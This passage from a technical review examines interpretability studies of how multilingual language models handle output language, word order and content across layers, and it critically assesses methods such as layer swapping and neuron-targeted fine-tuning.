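The findings are mixed for the persistent-language view. The output language can be encoded in a single direction, whereas the strong version of the view requires it to take up a large share of every hidden state. However, the model must keep the name of the specific target language somewhere until layer 24, most likely at the positions where the prompt states it.

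### Features that represent a language without controlling it

Qian and Scherrer also asked whether the switch to English corresponds to a few recognisable features. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one thing, such as French text. They measured how well the 50 most relevant directions could account for the difference between the average successful state and the average failing state.

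For pairs that switched to English, the features captured 80% of the difference at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17. They captured the least at the layers where the difference had its effect. Adding the features for the new language, removing those for the old one, or doing both gave English outputs in 0% to 5% of cases, compared with 76% to 97% for ordinary donor states at the same layer. Using up to 100 features, or four times the strength, did not help.

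Closely related languages showed the reverse. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish and between Ukrainian and Russian, yet changing those features did not switch the output language. Even substituting the complete donor state switched the language of only 6% or 7% of the outputs. The model distinguishes these languages at the last token, but by these layers it may be taking the output language from other tokens, such as the language names in the prompt.

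The language information for Swedish is thus easy to find in a hidden state but does not control the output from there. Feature-based accounts have the opposite problem, since a search limited to nameable features would have missed the English switch.

The features were more useful for checking when content is settled. Qian and Scherrer removed the features specific to each donor's sentence and kept those common to nearly all sentences. This improved the result by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. The sentence-specific features thus begin to matter at layer 17, the same layer as the matched donor.

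These findings come from Gemma, whose autoencoders reproduced the hidden states with 90% to 96% accuracy. Accuracy for Qwen's autoencoders was only 45% to 73%. The features also failed to switch Qwen's language, but this could be because the autoencoders didn't reproduce part of the hidden state. Accuracy was even lower for Llama, and the researchers did not attempt the test on it.

### Word order before vocabulary

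An output language determines word order as well as vocabulary. French usually puts an adjective after the noun and Dutch puts it before, so the word after "the" in "the green car" is usually the noun in French and the adjective in Dutch. *Separating Syntax from Language* tests whether a model settles word order separately from vocabulary. One prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and stops after "J'ai vu la". The other asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and stops before the adjective. Copying the last token's state from the Dutch prompt into the French one can change the word order, the vocabulary and the content, and the next word shows which of these changed.

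Without a patch, Llama 3 8B continued with "voiture" (French for "car"). A patch at layer 14 made "verte" (French for "green") the most likely word. The model had switched to the adjective-first order of Dutch, but it still used French vocabulary and still described a green car. Patches from layer 17 onward produced "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and those from layer 19 onward produced "rode" (Dutch for "red").

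The study used 197 noun phrases in eight languages, along with smaller sets of sentences that differ in the position of the verb. The table gives the largest average rise in probability for each type of word in the noun phrases, and the layer where it occurred:

| Model | New word order only | New order and language | New order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
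| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

The models settled word order first, then language, then content in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type. In the ninth, Llama settled word order and language at the same layer, as it also did on a small sample of 27 natural sentences.

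The step from language to content is well supported here and matches what Dumas and colleagues found. The evidence for a separate word-order step is weaker. Its average effect never exceeded 0.10 and was close to zero in mGPT. The test also covers only a single word, so it can't distinguish a state that carries the word order of Dutch from one that carries only "an adjective comes next".

In Llama and Aya, one attention head contributed most to the change in word order. To test whether it responds to word order or to language, the researchers replaced its output during translation into French with its average output for other languages. The average from Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, changed the prediction little, while the German average shifted it towards the adjective. Neither replacement made German or Vietnamese words noticeably more likely. The effects were small, as expected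 from a single head, and weaker in Aya than in Llama.

When Llama translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the logit lens decoded its middle layers to "apple", which comes before "red" in French. When Llama translated into German, they decoded to "red". If the model had first composed the answer in English and then translated it, "red" should have come first both times. The English words instead followed the word order of the target language. This fits much better with the middle layers representing concepts that lie close to English words than with them holding an English sentence to be translated.

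mGPT is informative for a different reason. Its training data have no dominant language, and the lens found no English in its middle layers. It nevertheless settled the language before the content, so this order does not depend on an English stage.

### When the task is not translation

Most of the evidence comes from translation prompts, which name the output language. A model that answers a French question has to infer from the question that it should reply in French. Fierro and colleagues studied sentence completion, which is closer to this second case. They copied the last token's state from English prompts into prompts in other languages, using the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM.

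Patching middle-layer states from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt for the official language of France produced "París", in Spanish. The patched state carried the relation (capital of) but not English. When the Spanish prompt was for the capital of Germany instead, patches in somewhat later layers produced "Berlin", spelled as in English rather than Spanish ("Berlín"). By then the state also carried English, but not yet the answer "Paris". These models therefore settle the relation first, then the language, and finally the answer.

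This order is easier to reconcile with the one Dumas and colleagues found than they suggest when they call the two opposites. In both, the model settles the output language before the finished answer. In factual recall, it first settles the relation, meaning the kind of answer required. The translation experiments could not detect when the model settles the relation, because every prompt asked for a translation.

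Nearly all of these patches also changed activations only at the last token, the position that produces the next word. They show the layer at which information starts to have an effect there, but the model may have computed that information at another position in a much earlier layer. A patch that has no effect is even weaker evidence, because later layers can restore what it removed.

The evidence is also limited by model size, because most of the models in which researchers have traced the order have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The exception is the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, on which Dumas and colleagues repeated their single-word test. Kim and colleagues patched the last token in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, using questions that require two facts, but they were looking for the components that connect those facts and did not separate the output language from the content.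 It is still unknown whether larger models settle language and content in the same order when they reason at length instead of just naming a word or a capital.

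## How training data, model size and training time change the pattern

Most of the models discussed so far were trained mainly on English, so it is hard to tell which parts of the pattern come from English and which would appear in any multilingual model. Models with a different dominant language, or with none, can help separate the two.

### Models trained on Japanese

If the middle layers decode to English only because English was the most common language in training, a model trained mainly on Japanese should decode to Japanese. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp-3 on Japanese sentences with a word missing. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training, mostly on Japanese, while LLM-jp-3 was trained on similar amounts of English and Japanese from the start. At each layer, the researchers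 used the logit lens to compare the probability of the Japanese answer with that of its English translation.

| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Main language of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% | Japanese |

The training data clearly affect which language dominates, but the most common language in the data does not always do so. LLM-jp-3 was trained on almost as much English as Japanese, yet little English appeared in its layers when it processed Japanese. Swallow kept much of the English found in Llama-2's layers, even though 90% of its further training was in Japanese. Either the language a model learns first has a lasting effect, or the further training was too short to displace it.

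Models for Chinese, French and Arabic gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. Claire, a version of Mistral trained further only on French, showed little French in its middle layers when translating. Lucie, trained on about equal parts English and French, sometimes gave the English answer a higher probability in French sentences. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because some of the English answers are also French words.

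The scoring method may exaggerate the differences between models. Many of the 166 test words take several tokens, and the method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, which makes words with more tokens look less likely. If every token has a probability of 80%, a two-token word scores 64% and a six-token word 26%. Llama-2 can split a single Chinese or Japanese character into several tokens, so part of its apparent preference for English may come from its vocabulary.

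The language decoded from the middle layers also depends on the task, as translation shows. When the models were asked for the Chinese equivalent of the French word "préparation", the middle layers of Llama-2 decoded to "prepar", those of LLM-jp-3 to 準備 and those of Swallow to a mixture of the two. Zhong and colleagues count 準備 as Japanese because the expected Chinese answer was 准备. But 準備 is also the traditional Chinese spelling, so this example doesn't clearly show that the middle layers were using Japanese.

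The wider pattern does not depend on one word. In both Japanese models, the probability of Japanese rose in the later middle layers when the target language was closer to Japanese, and it rose in earlier ones when the source language was closer. In LLM-jp-3, a language similar to the source often peaked first, then one similar to the target, and finally the target. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade". This cascade is hard to reconcile with a workflow that has a single working language, although a model with two dominant languages might switch between them.

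They also asked 49 questions whose answers differ between countries. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered "English", written in Japanese, while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered "Japanese". Across the questions in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers mostly favoured the American answer. But the test compared American answers in English with Japanese answers in Japanese, so it cannot separate a preference for English words from a preference for American facts. To do that, it would also have needed to include the American answers in Japanese.

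### Chinese Llama, BLOOMZ and Aya-23

Zhao and colleagues found a more complete change of language in Chinese Llama, a version of Llama with a larger vocabulary, further training on Chinese text and a final round of training on Chinese instructions. Its middle layers decoded mainly to Chinese whatever the language of the query, and the researchers found no language-specific neurons in it. The English-workflow view predicts this if "English" stands for the dominant language. However, Zhao and colleagues note that such heavy training can make a model worse at other languages, so some of the Chinese may come from queries that the model could no longer handle properly.

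Two later studies of closely related models differ on how much English remains. In a 13-billion-parameter version, Zhong and colleagues found a mixture of English and Chinese, as in Swallow. Trinley and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter version with additional training on Chinese instructions, and found Chinese ahead in most layers when the model translated from English into Chinese. Translating into Chinese would favour Chinese in any model, but Llama-3.1 kept English ahead until the final layers on the same task, so the further training did make a difference.

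BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, has no comparable dominant language. To see how far its languages rely on the same neurons, Zhao and colleagues calculated

overlap(x, y) = |N_x ∩ N_y| / |N_y|

where N_x and N_y are the sets of neurons that their method, PLND, detects for languages x and y. If it finds 200 neurons for French and 50 of them are also on the Spanish list, the overlap of Spanish with French is 25%. Their main text describes BLOOMZ as similar to Vicuna and Mistral, but the appendix, which contains the measurements, reports much less overlap between languages.

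Low neuron overlap can be compatible with the shared space that Wu and colleagues found in BLOOM's middle layers, because a model can use different neurons for two languages and still produce similar hidden states. Zhao and colleagues also did not report the overlap layer by layer, so neurons in the first and last layers could account for most of the separation.

Aya-23 lies somewhere between an English-centred model and one without a dominant language. Trinley and colleagues measured the probability of the answer in 13 languages during 54 translation tasks. When the 8-billion-parameter Aya translated from English into Chinese, layers 20 to 27 gave noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama-3.1 gave little probability to any language except English and, at the end, Chinese. Over all the tasks, the two models' probabilities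 differed significantly for eight of the 13 languages.

Aya therefore draws on related languages, but English was still the most likely language in the Chinese example and significantly more likely than the others overall. The Japanese result may also have a simpler explanation, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters and a token can belong to both. Trinley and colleagues used word lists designed to limit this overlap, which makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

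Training data had less influence on which languages shared neurons. Trinley and colleagues took French and Chinese sentences and replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the words with translations into another language. The French-based mixtures shared slightly more neurons in all three models, even the Chinese-trained one, where the researchers had expected the Chinese-based mixtures to share more. The average difference was about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five languages they mixed in use the Latin alphabet, so a shared script may explain the difference better than training does.

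### A model trained without English

Even a balanced model such as BLOOM was trained on a lot of English. In a more controlled experiment, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. One more model was trained on equal parts of those four languages, with no English.

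The researchers divided the activity of each layer into features and measured how evenly each feature responds to different languages. If A_l(f) is the number of short texts in language l that activate feature f, then

p_l(f) = A_l(f) / Σ_k A_k(f)

H(f) = −Σ_l p_l(f) log p_l(f)

This "language entropy" works like LAPE's measure for neurons, but its scale runs from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all five. A feature active in 50 French texts, 50 German texts and no others scores 0.43. The researchers calculated a value for each layer by averaging the scores of its features, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

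In the 12-layer models, language entropy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern was the same whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text, and it also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B. Entropy also rose and fell in the model trained without English, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

This model was trained on no English, apart from stray words that may appear on web pages in other languages, so English cannot be what makes its middle layers shared. Of all the results on training data, this is the clearest evidence that sharing does not require English as a pivot.

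High language entropy does not show that the shared features belong to no language. If the model turned every input into French, features for French words would also have high entropy. With equal amounts of training data in each language, there is no obvious reason for French to take this role, but language entropy could not detect it if it did. Applying the logit lens to the same model would show whether one language is more prominent than the others in its middle layers.

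The researchers' four-layer models did not show the rise and fall. All four layers had similar entropy, although the models had the same general type of architecture, so the researchers' description of the shared space as a property of the architecture is too strong. They suggest that the pattern requires a minimum size, but the four-layer models also learned from simple stories instead of web text, so depth, number of parameters and type of text all differed at once.

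Above that minimum, the effect of size is uncertain. Larger Gemma and Qwen models switch to the language of the question earlier, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model. The experiment without English used a model with about 178 million parameters, so it cannot show whether a large model would develop the same kind of sharing.

How words are split into tokens also affects the early layers. The researchers built the vocabulary from equal amounts of all five languages, but Arabic words still often split into small fragments. Layers up to about the third mostly reassembled these fragments into words, leaving fewer layers to work out what the text meant. Text in a language that is well represented in training can therefore still reach the shared layers later or in a poorer form.

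### Newer generations of models

Most evidence that English dominates the middle layers comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original workflow paper, doubted that this pattern would hold for newer models, partly because some now do better in other languages than in English on certain tasks. Such results would be surprising if the models solved every task in English, since translating in and out should only add errors. The results are not decisive, because a translated question can be easier than the original and some facts may be easier to recall in the language in which the model learned them.

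Their comparison of neurons across 20 models used two summary measures. The first is the shared-neuron ratio,

ratio = |N_shared| / [ (1/|L|) Σ_l |N_exclusive,l| ]

where L is the set of six languages, N_shared contains the neurons that all six need, and N_exclusive,l contains the other neurons that language l needs. A model with 300 shared neurons and an average of 200 exclusive ones per language has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio only counts neurons, so it does not show how much they matter.

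The language-agnostic score adds their importance:

score = log( 1 + (1/|L|) Σ_l Imp_l )

Imp_l is the importance of the shared neurons relative to the exclusive ones in language l. The score is log 2, or about 0.69, if the two groups matter equally in every language, and about 6.9 if the shared neurons matter 1,000 times as much. Early models such as the first Llama and Qwen-1.5 scored about 1, while recent ones such as Qwen-2.5 scored far higher.

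Chen and colleagues measured multilingual ability with translated exam questions and maths problems, and found that the shared-neuron ratio rose with it. The correlation between the two averaged 0.92 within groups of similarly sized models from the same series.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because some groups are very small. One contains only three models, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5. Three unrelated points would produce a correlation this high about one time in eight, although an average this high across several groups is less likely to arise by chance. Newer generations also tend to be trained on more and better data, so almost anything that improved from one release to the next would correlate with ability.

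Part of the link could come from how shared neurons are defined. A neuron counts as shared only if it matters in all six languages, which include Swahili and Thai. A model that is very weak in Swahili may have few neurons that matter consistently for it, and therefore few shared neurons. A higher ratio could then mean that the model has learned Swahili, without any change in how it handles French or Chinese.

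The results still revise Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons shared by all languages, only 0.02% of those in Mistral, were not responsible for general reasoning. If newer models have a language-agnostic core, as Chen and colleagues argue, that conclusion would apply only to an early stage of development, not to multilingual models in general.

Chen and colleagues did not retest Mistral, and they measured perplexity, whereas the earlier paper used maths problems, so the two results are not directly comparable. They also did not decode words from the middle layers, whose representations could still be close to English.

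### What forms first during training

Comparing finished models cannot show the order in which the stages develop. For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, 200 in all. Half of the training text was English, and eight other languages shared the rest equally. The researchers did not deliberately include translations. At each checkpoint, they asked the model to translate 100 words between every pair of languages.

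The model learned to copy before it learned to translate. After 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat a given word 94% of the time and did well on simple grammar tests. When asked to translate, however, it mostly copied either a word from the examples in the prompt or the word it was supposed to translate. Copying peaked at 56% of the model's answers.

Copying can be a useful start, because related languages share many words. "Incorrectamente", for example, is a word in both Spanish and Portuguese. But copying the start of a word can also lead to a wrong translation. Asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), the model copied "irr" and continued in French with "irréparable". It began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations only after about 11 billion tokens of training, and copying then declined. By the end of training, at 37 billion tokens,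 it translated 32.1% of the words correctly.

To find out when different parts of the model formed, Körner and colleagues divided it into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), a middle block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). They combined blocks from different checkpoints without further training. If a middle block from an early checkpoint works well between the final bottom and top blocks, it must already perform most of the middle block's function in the final model.

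Replacing the final model's middle block with the one from 18.8 billion tokens into training still gave 90% of the final accuracy, and using the one from 25 billion tokens gave 98%. The middle block was therefore largely ready about halfway through training, before the whole model could make full use of it. Replacing only the top block with an earlier version worked about as well for versions from the first half of training and slightly worse for later ones.

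Inserting only the middle block from the final checkpoint into an earlier checkpoint did not help, but every combination that included the final checkpoint's bottom block did. Körner and colleagues conclude that the bottom and middle blocks develop together instead of one after the other. They also found the stages less distinct than earlier work had suggested. In the logit lens, the possible answers in different languages separated only in the top block.

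They suggest this is because translating a word only requires moving into a shared space and out again, whereas a maths problem might require more from the middle layers. If so, the experiment can show when a model learns to connect its languages, but not when it learns to solve tasks between those two steps.

The dates also depend on how well blocks from different checkpoints work together. An early middle block that can already do its part might still fail because it has not learned to use the format of the hidden states it gets from the final bottom block. The true date would then be earlier than 18.8 billion tokens. Conversely, a block might score well even if it passes its input on almost unchanged. Running the final model without its middle block would show how much that block contributes to translation.

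### Changes later in training

Bayazit and colleagues studied checkpoints from much longer training runs, taken between about 210 billion and four trillion tokens. Their earliest checkpoint was already trained on more than five times as much text as the whole run in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They compared OLMo-2, which learned mainly from English, with the highly multilingual Apertus, on sentences in 21 languages. At each checkpoint, they estimated each layer's language both from decoded words and from clusters of hidden states.

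In OLMo-2, the hidden states already formed distinct language clusters at the first checkpoint. The leading language among the decoded words became clearer over roughly the first 20% to 30% of training. A language other than that of the text rarely received a probability of at least 60% for the clusters. This was more common for the decoded words, and it slowly increased during training. The researchers attribute the increase to a bias towards English in the decoding part of the model.

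In Apertus, by contrast, the leading language became much clearer with both methods between about 20% and 40% of training, and its average probability in the late layers then reached about 0.9. But as in the finished models, the two methods seldom identified the same leading language.

In both models, most changes were in the last quarter of the layers. This fits with how the middle block developed early in Körner and colleagues' model, and suggests that choosing words in the right language takes longer to learn than sharing concepts. But OLMo-2 and Apertus differ in more than their mix of languages, so the comparison cannot show that multilingual data caused the difference between them.

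### What depends on English

Middle layers share processing across languages even without English, with more language-specific processing before and after. The amount of English in the training text affects which words the middle layers decode to and how closely the features for other languages match those for English. In the models built for the transcoder study, the feature overlap between English and other languages grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. The other languages overlapped with one another by as much as 89%. This suggests that English is not the meeting point for all of them, because each language would then overlap with English at least as much as with the rest.

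English also seems to become the default output when it dominates training. The transcoder study found a few late-layer features that are active on most tokens in a given language and help select words in it. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, both in the small models and in Llama-3.2-1B. This fits Anthropic's finding that English words need less additional support in Claude than French or Chinese ones.

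A shared space could still begin as an English one that other languages join later. *When Meanings Meet* tests this at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM by comparing concepts taken from English prompts with concepts averaged over other languages. If English came first, the English concepts should have worked well earlier in training than the averaged ones, but they had an early advantage only when the answer was also in English.

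English therefore did not clearly come first, but the test may begin too late to tell. EuroLLM trained on four trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as the model in *Copy First, Translate Later*, and a brief English stage could have ended before the first of its 26 checkpoints.

In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the share of English fell from 50% to 32.5%, and the translated texts now paired several languages with one another instead of mainly with English. Word translation improved, especially for less well-represented languages such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian. The researchers credit the new translations, but the developers also added much more high-quality text at the same point. Separating the two effects would require a run that changed only the translations. If the researchers are right, languages can become better connected without more English.

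## Whether the division of layers can be used to improve models

If different layers handle different steps, a developer who knows which step goes wrong should be able to fix it by changing only the layers responsible. Several groups have tried this, and most report gains. But the gains may not be due to the division of layers, since a model may also improve because it has trained on more text or learned the format of a test. The comparisons each group made therefore matter as much as the gains.

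### Failures in the final translation step

Bafna and colleagues found that most correct word translations had already appeared in another language at an earlier layer. They propose that many incorrect translations result from a "translation barrier", in which the model finds the right concept but fails to express it in the target language. In their illustration, the middle layers decode to words for "cat" in several widely used languages, but the final layer does not produce the word in the target language.

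They measured this with 400 words in each of 108 language pairs. For a source word x, the translation loss is

TL(x) = max_i M′(output of layer i) − M(final output)

M is 1 if the final output is an accepted translation in the target language, and 0 if not. M′ is 1 if an earlier layer's output is an accepted translation in any language except the source language. Dividing the total loss by the number of wrong final answers gives the share of failures that come from translation. Suppose a model must translate "cat", "floor", "slow" and "cliff". Its earlier layers have the right concept for every word except "cliff", but it gives the right final answer only for "cat". The loss is 1 for "floor" and "slow" and 0 for the other two words, so translation accounts for two of the three failures, or 67%.

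On average, translation caused 59% of failures in Llama-3.1-8B and 50% in Aya-23-8B. It caused more than half of the failures in 78% of Llama's language pairs and 65% of Aya's. The share was highest, at 91.1%, when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. On four pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama found the right concept about as often as the smaller one and expressed it correctly more often. Translation still caused a large share of the larger model's failures.

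Better final layers would not help with every language. When the source was Telugu, Aya found the right concept for only about 25% of the words, so most of its failures came before any translation into the target language. Finding the concept also depended on the target language. With Spanish as the source, Aya's middle layers found the right concept 32.9 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic.

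The scoring probably makes the barrier look higher than it is. The earlier layers can match an accepted word in any of 35 languages, and the match can occur in any of several layers. The final output has to match a word in one language, and the lists of accepted words are short for less widely used languages. The lists average 9.5 words per concept for Spanish, but 2.3 for Marathi and 1.4 for Catalan. A correct Marathi synonym missing from the list would count as a translation failure. This could help explain why the share in Aya was 82.3% for Spanish to Catalan, even though the two languages are closely related. Bafna and colleagues had speakers check the Polish and Turkish lists, but those are longer, with about ten words per concept.

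### Tuning only the last layers

A related failure is giving the right answer in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues found that Qwen-3-32B answered 76% of Spanish exam questions correctly but wrote in Spanish only 0.3% of the time. BLOOM had the opposite problem, answering Hindi questions in Hindi 97% of the time but getting only 11% right, which is worse than guessing among four choices.

To find the layers that control the output language, they combined their whole-word version of the logit lens with the similarity between hidden states for the same prompt in different languages. In Qwen, the hidden states for different languages began to diverge around layer 55, where the decoded words also began to shift away from English. They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the last few layers, settling on one for BLOOM and two or three for Qwen (the paper gives both figures).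 The trained layers in Qwen hold about 1.5 billion of its 32 billion parameters.

The training set consisted of 2,500 exam questions on business subjects, with step-by-step reasoning in the language of the question. They tested the models on other subjects (MMLU), on maths problems (MGSM) and on questions about short passages (XQuAD). For comparison, they also trained all the layers, or a random selection of them. The table gives the averages for Qwen across languages:

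| Test and measure | Before | All layers | Random layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, right language | 65.6% | 99.5% | 65.9% | 99.2% |
| Maths, correct answer | 66.6% | 90.5% | 0.1% | 86.8% |
| Exams with English instructions, right language | 8.4% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Exams with English instructions, correct answer | 60.5% | 78.8% | 1.7% | 74.4% |
| Passages, right language | 81.1% | 100% | 47.4% | 99.8% |
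| Passages, word overlap with the correct answer | 55.5% | 57.6% | 0.4% | 55.9% |

Training only the last layers made the model answer in the right language almost as reliably as training the whole model, with much less computation. When the prompts for the passage test also contained misleading English answers, 97.6% of answers were in the right language after training only the last layers, compared with 76.0% after full training.

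The results are less clear evidence that the last layers handle only language. Qwen's score on the maths problems in English rose from 66.0% to 95.6%, but it had already answered all of them in English before training, so better control of the output language cannot explain the gain. Training the last layers alone may have taught the model to write out its reasoning or to present its answer in the expected form.

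Training only the random layers is a poor comparison because the resulting models almost entirely stopped working, for unclear reasons. Full training changed the same layers along with all the others without this damage, so changing them is not harmful in itself. A fairer comparison would be to train a block of neighbouring middle layers until the model fitted the business questions equally well.

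Tamo and colleagues also found that the middle layers still produced similar hidden states for different languages after the training, and they take this as evidence that the repair left the model's reasoning intact. But this result was certain in advance, because training the last layers cannot change what the frozen layers below them compute for the same prompt.

The training made some results worse. In Hindi, Qwen's overlap with the correct answers on the passage test fell from 29.5% to 17.1%, even though the share of its answers written in Hindi rose from 85% to 100%. Full training caused a similar drop in overlap. English was not among the five languages of the training questions, and the share of English questions that BLOOM answered in English fell from 99% to 87.5% with the chosen settings and to 35% with some others.

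### Joining layers from two models

A more ambitious use of the division is to combine a skill from one model with a language from another. Maths instruction data are plentiful in English but scarce in Swahili, while general Swahili instructions are easier to find. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on English maths problems and another on general instructions in the target language, then combined the two without further training.

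The researchers first checked which weights the training had changed. In the language-tuned models, the largest changes were in the attention weights of the first and last few layers. In the maths-tuned models, the first 16 of the 32 layers changed little, and most of the change was in the second half. When they returned the first five and last two layers of a maths-tuned model to their original values, the model kept its improvement in maths.

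This suggested that those layers were free for another purpose. The procedure for a merged model is as follows:

1. Take the bottom three to five layers from the language-tuned model, and up to two layers from its top.
2. Take the middle layers from the maths-tuned model.
3. If desired, average the weights of the two models in one or two layers at each boundary, so that the change is less abrupt.
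4. Average the remaining weights, such as those of the output step.

For a boundary layer, the weights are

θ_merged = (α_maths · θ_maths + α_language · θ_language) / (α_maths + α_language)

where θ stands for the same weight in each model and the two α values set how much each model counts. With equal α values, weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. The boundary layers turned out to make no significant difference, perhaps because the two copies had not trained long enough to drift far apart.

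For each language, Bandarkar and colleagues paired three language-tuned models with three maths-tuned ones, which gave nine merged models. The table shows the average percentage of MGSM problems solved, including a simpler method that averages all the weights of the two models:

| Language | Original Llama | Language-tuned | Maths-tuned | All weights averaged | Layers swapped, default | Layers swapped, best setting |
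|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Swapping layers helped in Swahili and Telugu, where the merged models did better than both of the original models. In Japanese they did worse than the maths-tuned model, and in Bengali about the same. Across the four languages, the default merged models and the maths-tuned models both averaged 32.7%. Even with the best setting for each language, the averages do not show an advantage over the maths-tuned models as large as the 10% that Bandarkar and colleagues report for their method.

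They suggest that the method is most useful for languages in which the original model is weak, and that their Japanese models were poor to begin with. Both suggestions are plausible. The gains are also small in absolute terms. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so the 2.9-point gain in Swahili is about seven problems.

For Swahili, the researchers also trained single models on the maths and Swahili data together. These averaged 32.1%, almost the same as the merged models. The best merged model scored 36.4% with the default setting, compared with 32.8% for the best jointly trained one, which the researchers take as a sign that merging can reach higher scores. However, the merged model was the best of nine and the jointly trained model was the best of three, and the best of a larger group will usually score higher. Merging does have a practical advantage, because developers can add a language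 to a finished maths model without training it again.

The check on the first five layers is weaker evidence for a division by layer than it seems, because maths training had barely changed them, so returning them to their original values undid very little. The procedure also worked without taking any complete layers from the top of the language-tuned model, which is surprising if those layers are essential for writing in the language. However, the test may not reveal whether they are, because the answer to each problem is a number. Reversing the merge, with language-tuned layers in the middle and maths-tuned layers at the ends, would test more directly whether position matters.

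Bandarkar and colleagues explain the success of layer swapping by saying that models like Llama do most of their processing in English, with the outer layers translating into and out of it. But the method only needs the middle layers to work similarly for English and Swahili problems, which the shared-concept view also predicts. English maths training on its own raised the Swahili score by 4.7 points, so some of the skill carried over. Bandarkar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether swapping works in models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. If it did, an English pivot would be a less likely explanation.

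### Training language-specific neurons

Zhao and colleagues tried a more selective method. They used PLND to identify the neurons that matter for each language, then trained only those neurons, around 0.1% of the parameters, on next-word prediction with a few hundred Wikipedia articles in that language. They used the original Mistral 7B, which had not been instruction-trained.

With 400 documents per language, the average scores in German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 3.4 points in maths, 4.4 in reading comprehension, 4.3 in everyday knowledge and 2.3 in summarisation, or 3.6 overall. They also trained separate models for four languages in which Mistral is weaker. The scores below are averages over the same four tasks, and the English row is an average over the four models:

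| Language tested | Before training | Random neurons trained | Language-specific neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

The gains in the four languages average 2.2 points (the paper's summary gives 2.3), which is a lot for so little text. But English, which was not in the training text, gained 3.5 points, more than any of the languages the models trained on. Zhao and colleagues credit this to a clear division of responsibilities between the neurons, but such a division should have left English roughly unchanged.

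A more likely explanation is that many of the neurons PLND selects for Thai also matter for English, so training them could easily change both. Training random neurons on the same amount of Wikipedia text brought no gain, so the text alone was not enough. But random neurons are as weak a control here as in the deactivation tests, since training them may have no visible effect whatever they learn. Using Thai text to train the neurons selected for French would show whether improving Thai requires the neurons selected for Thai or just influential ones.

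The amount of text also matters, since scores were worse with 800 documents than with 400. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to Wikipedia, and suggest mixing in other kinds of text. A developer would therefore need a way to tell when to stop, and the best stopping point may differ between languages. The experiment also did not compare neurons from different stages, so it provides little evidence on whether the layers divide the work as MWork describes.

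Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples of either XQuAD or XNLI and tested them on the same task in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected neurons with LAPE and with a method of their own, which compares each neuron's activity with a high percentile instead of zero. The two methods selected largely different neurons.

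In one set of experiments, Mondal and colleagues trained chosen neurons along with the attention layers. Llama scored 80.2% on XNLI in Vietnamese when they trained the English neurons, 80.1% with the Vietnamese neurons, and 80.1% with ten random neurons per layer. The results for Hindi and Urdu varied just as little. They conclude that training the attention layers was already enough to learn the task, so training the neurons as well added little.

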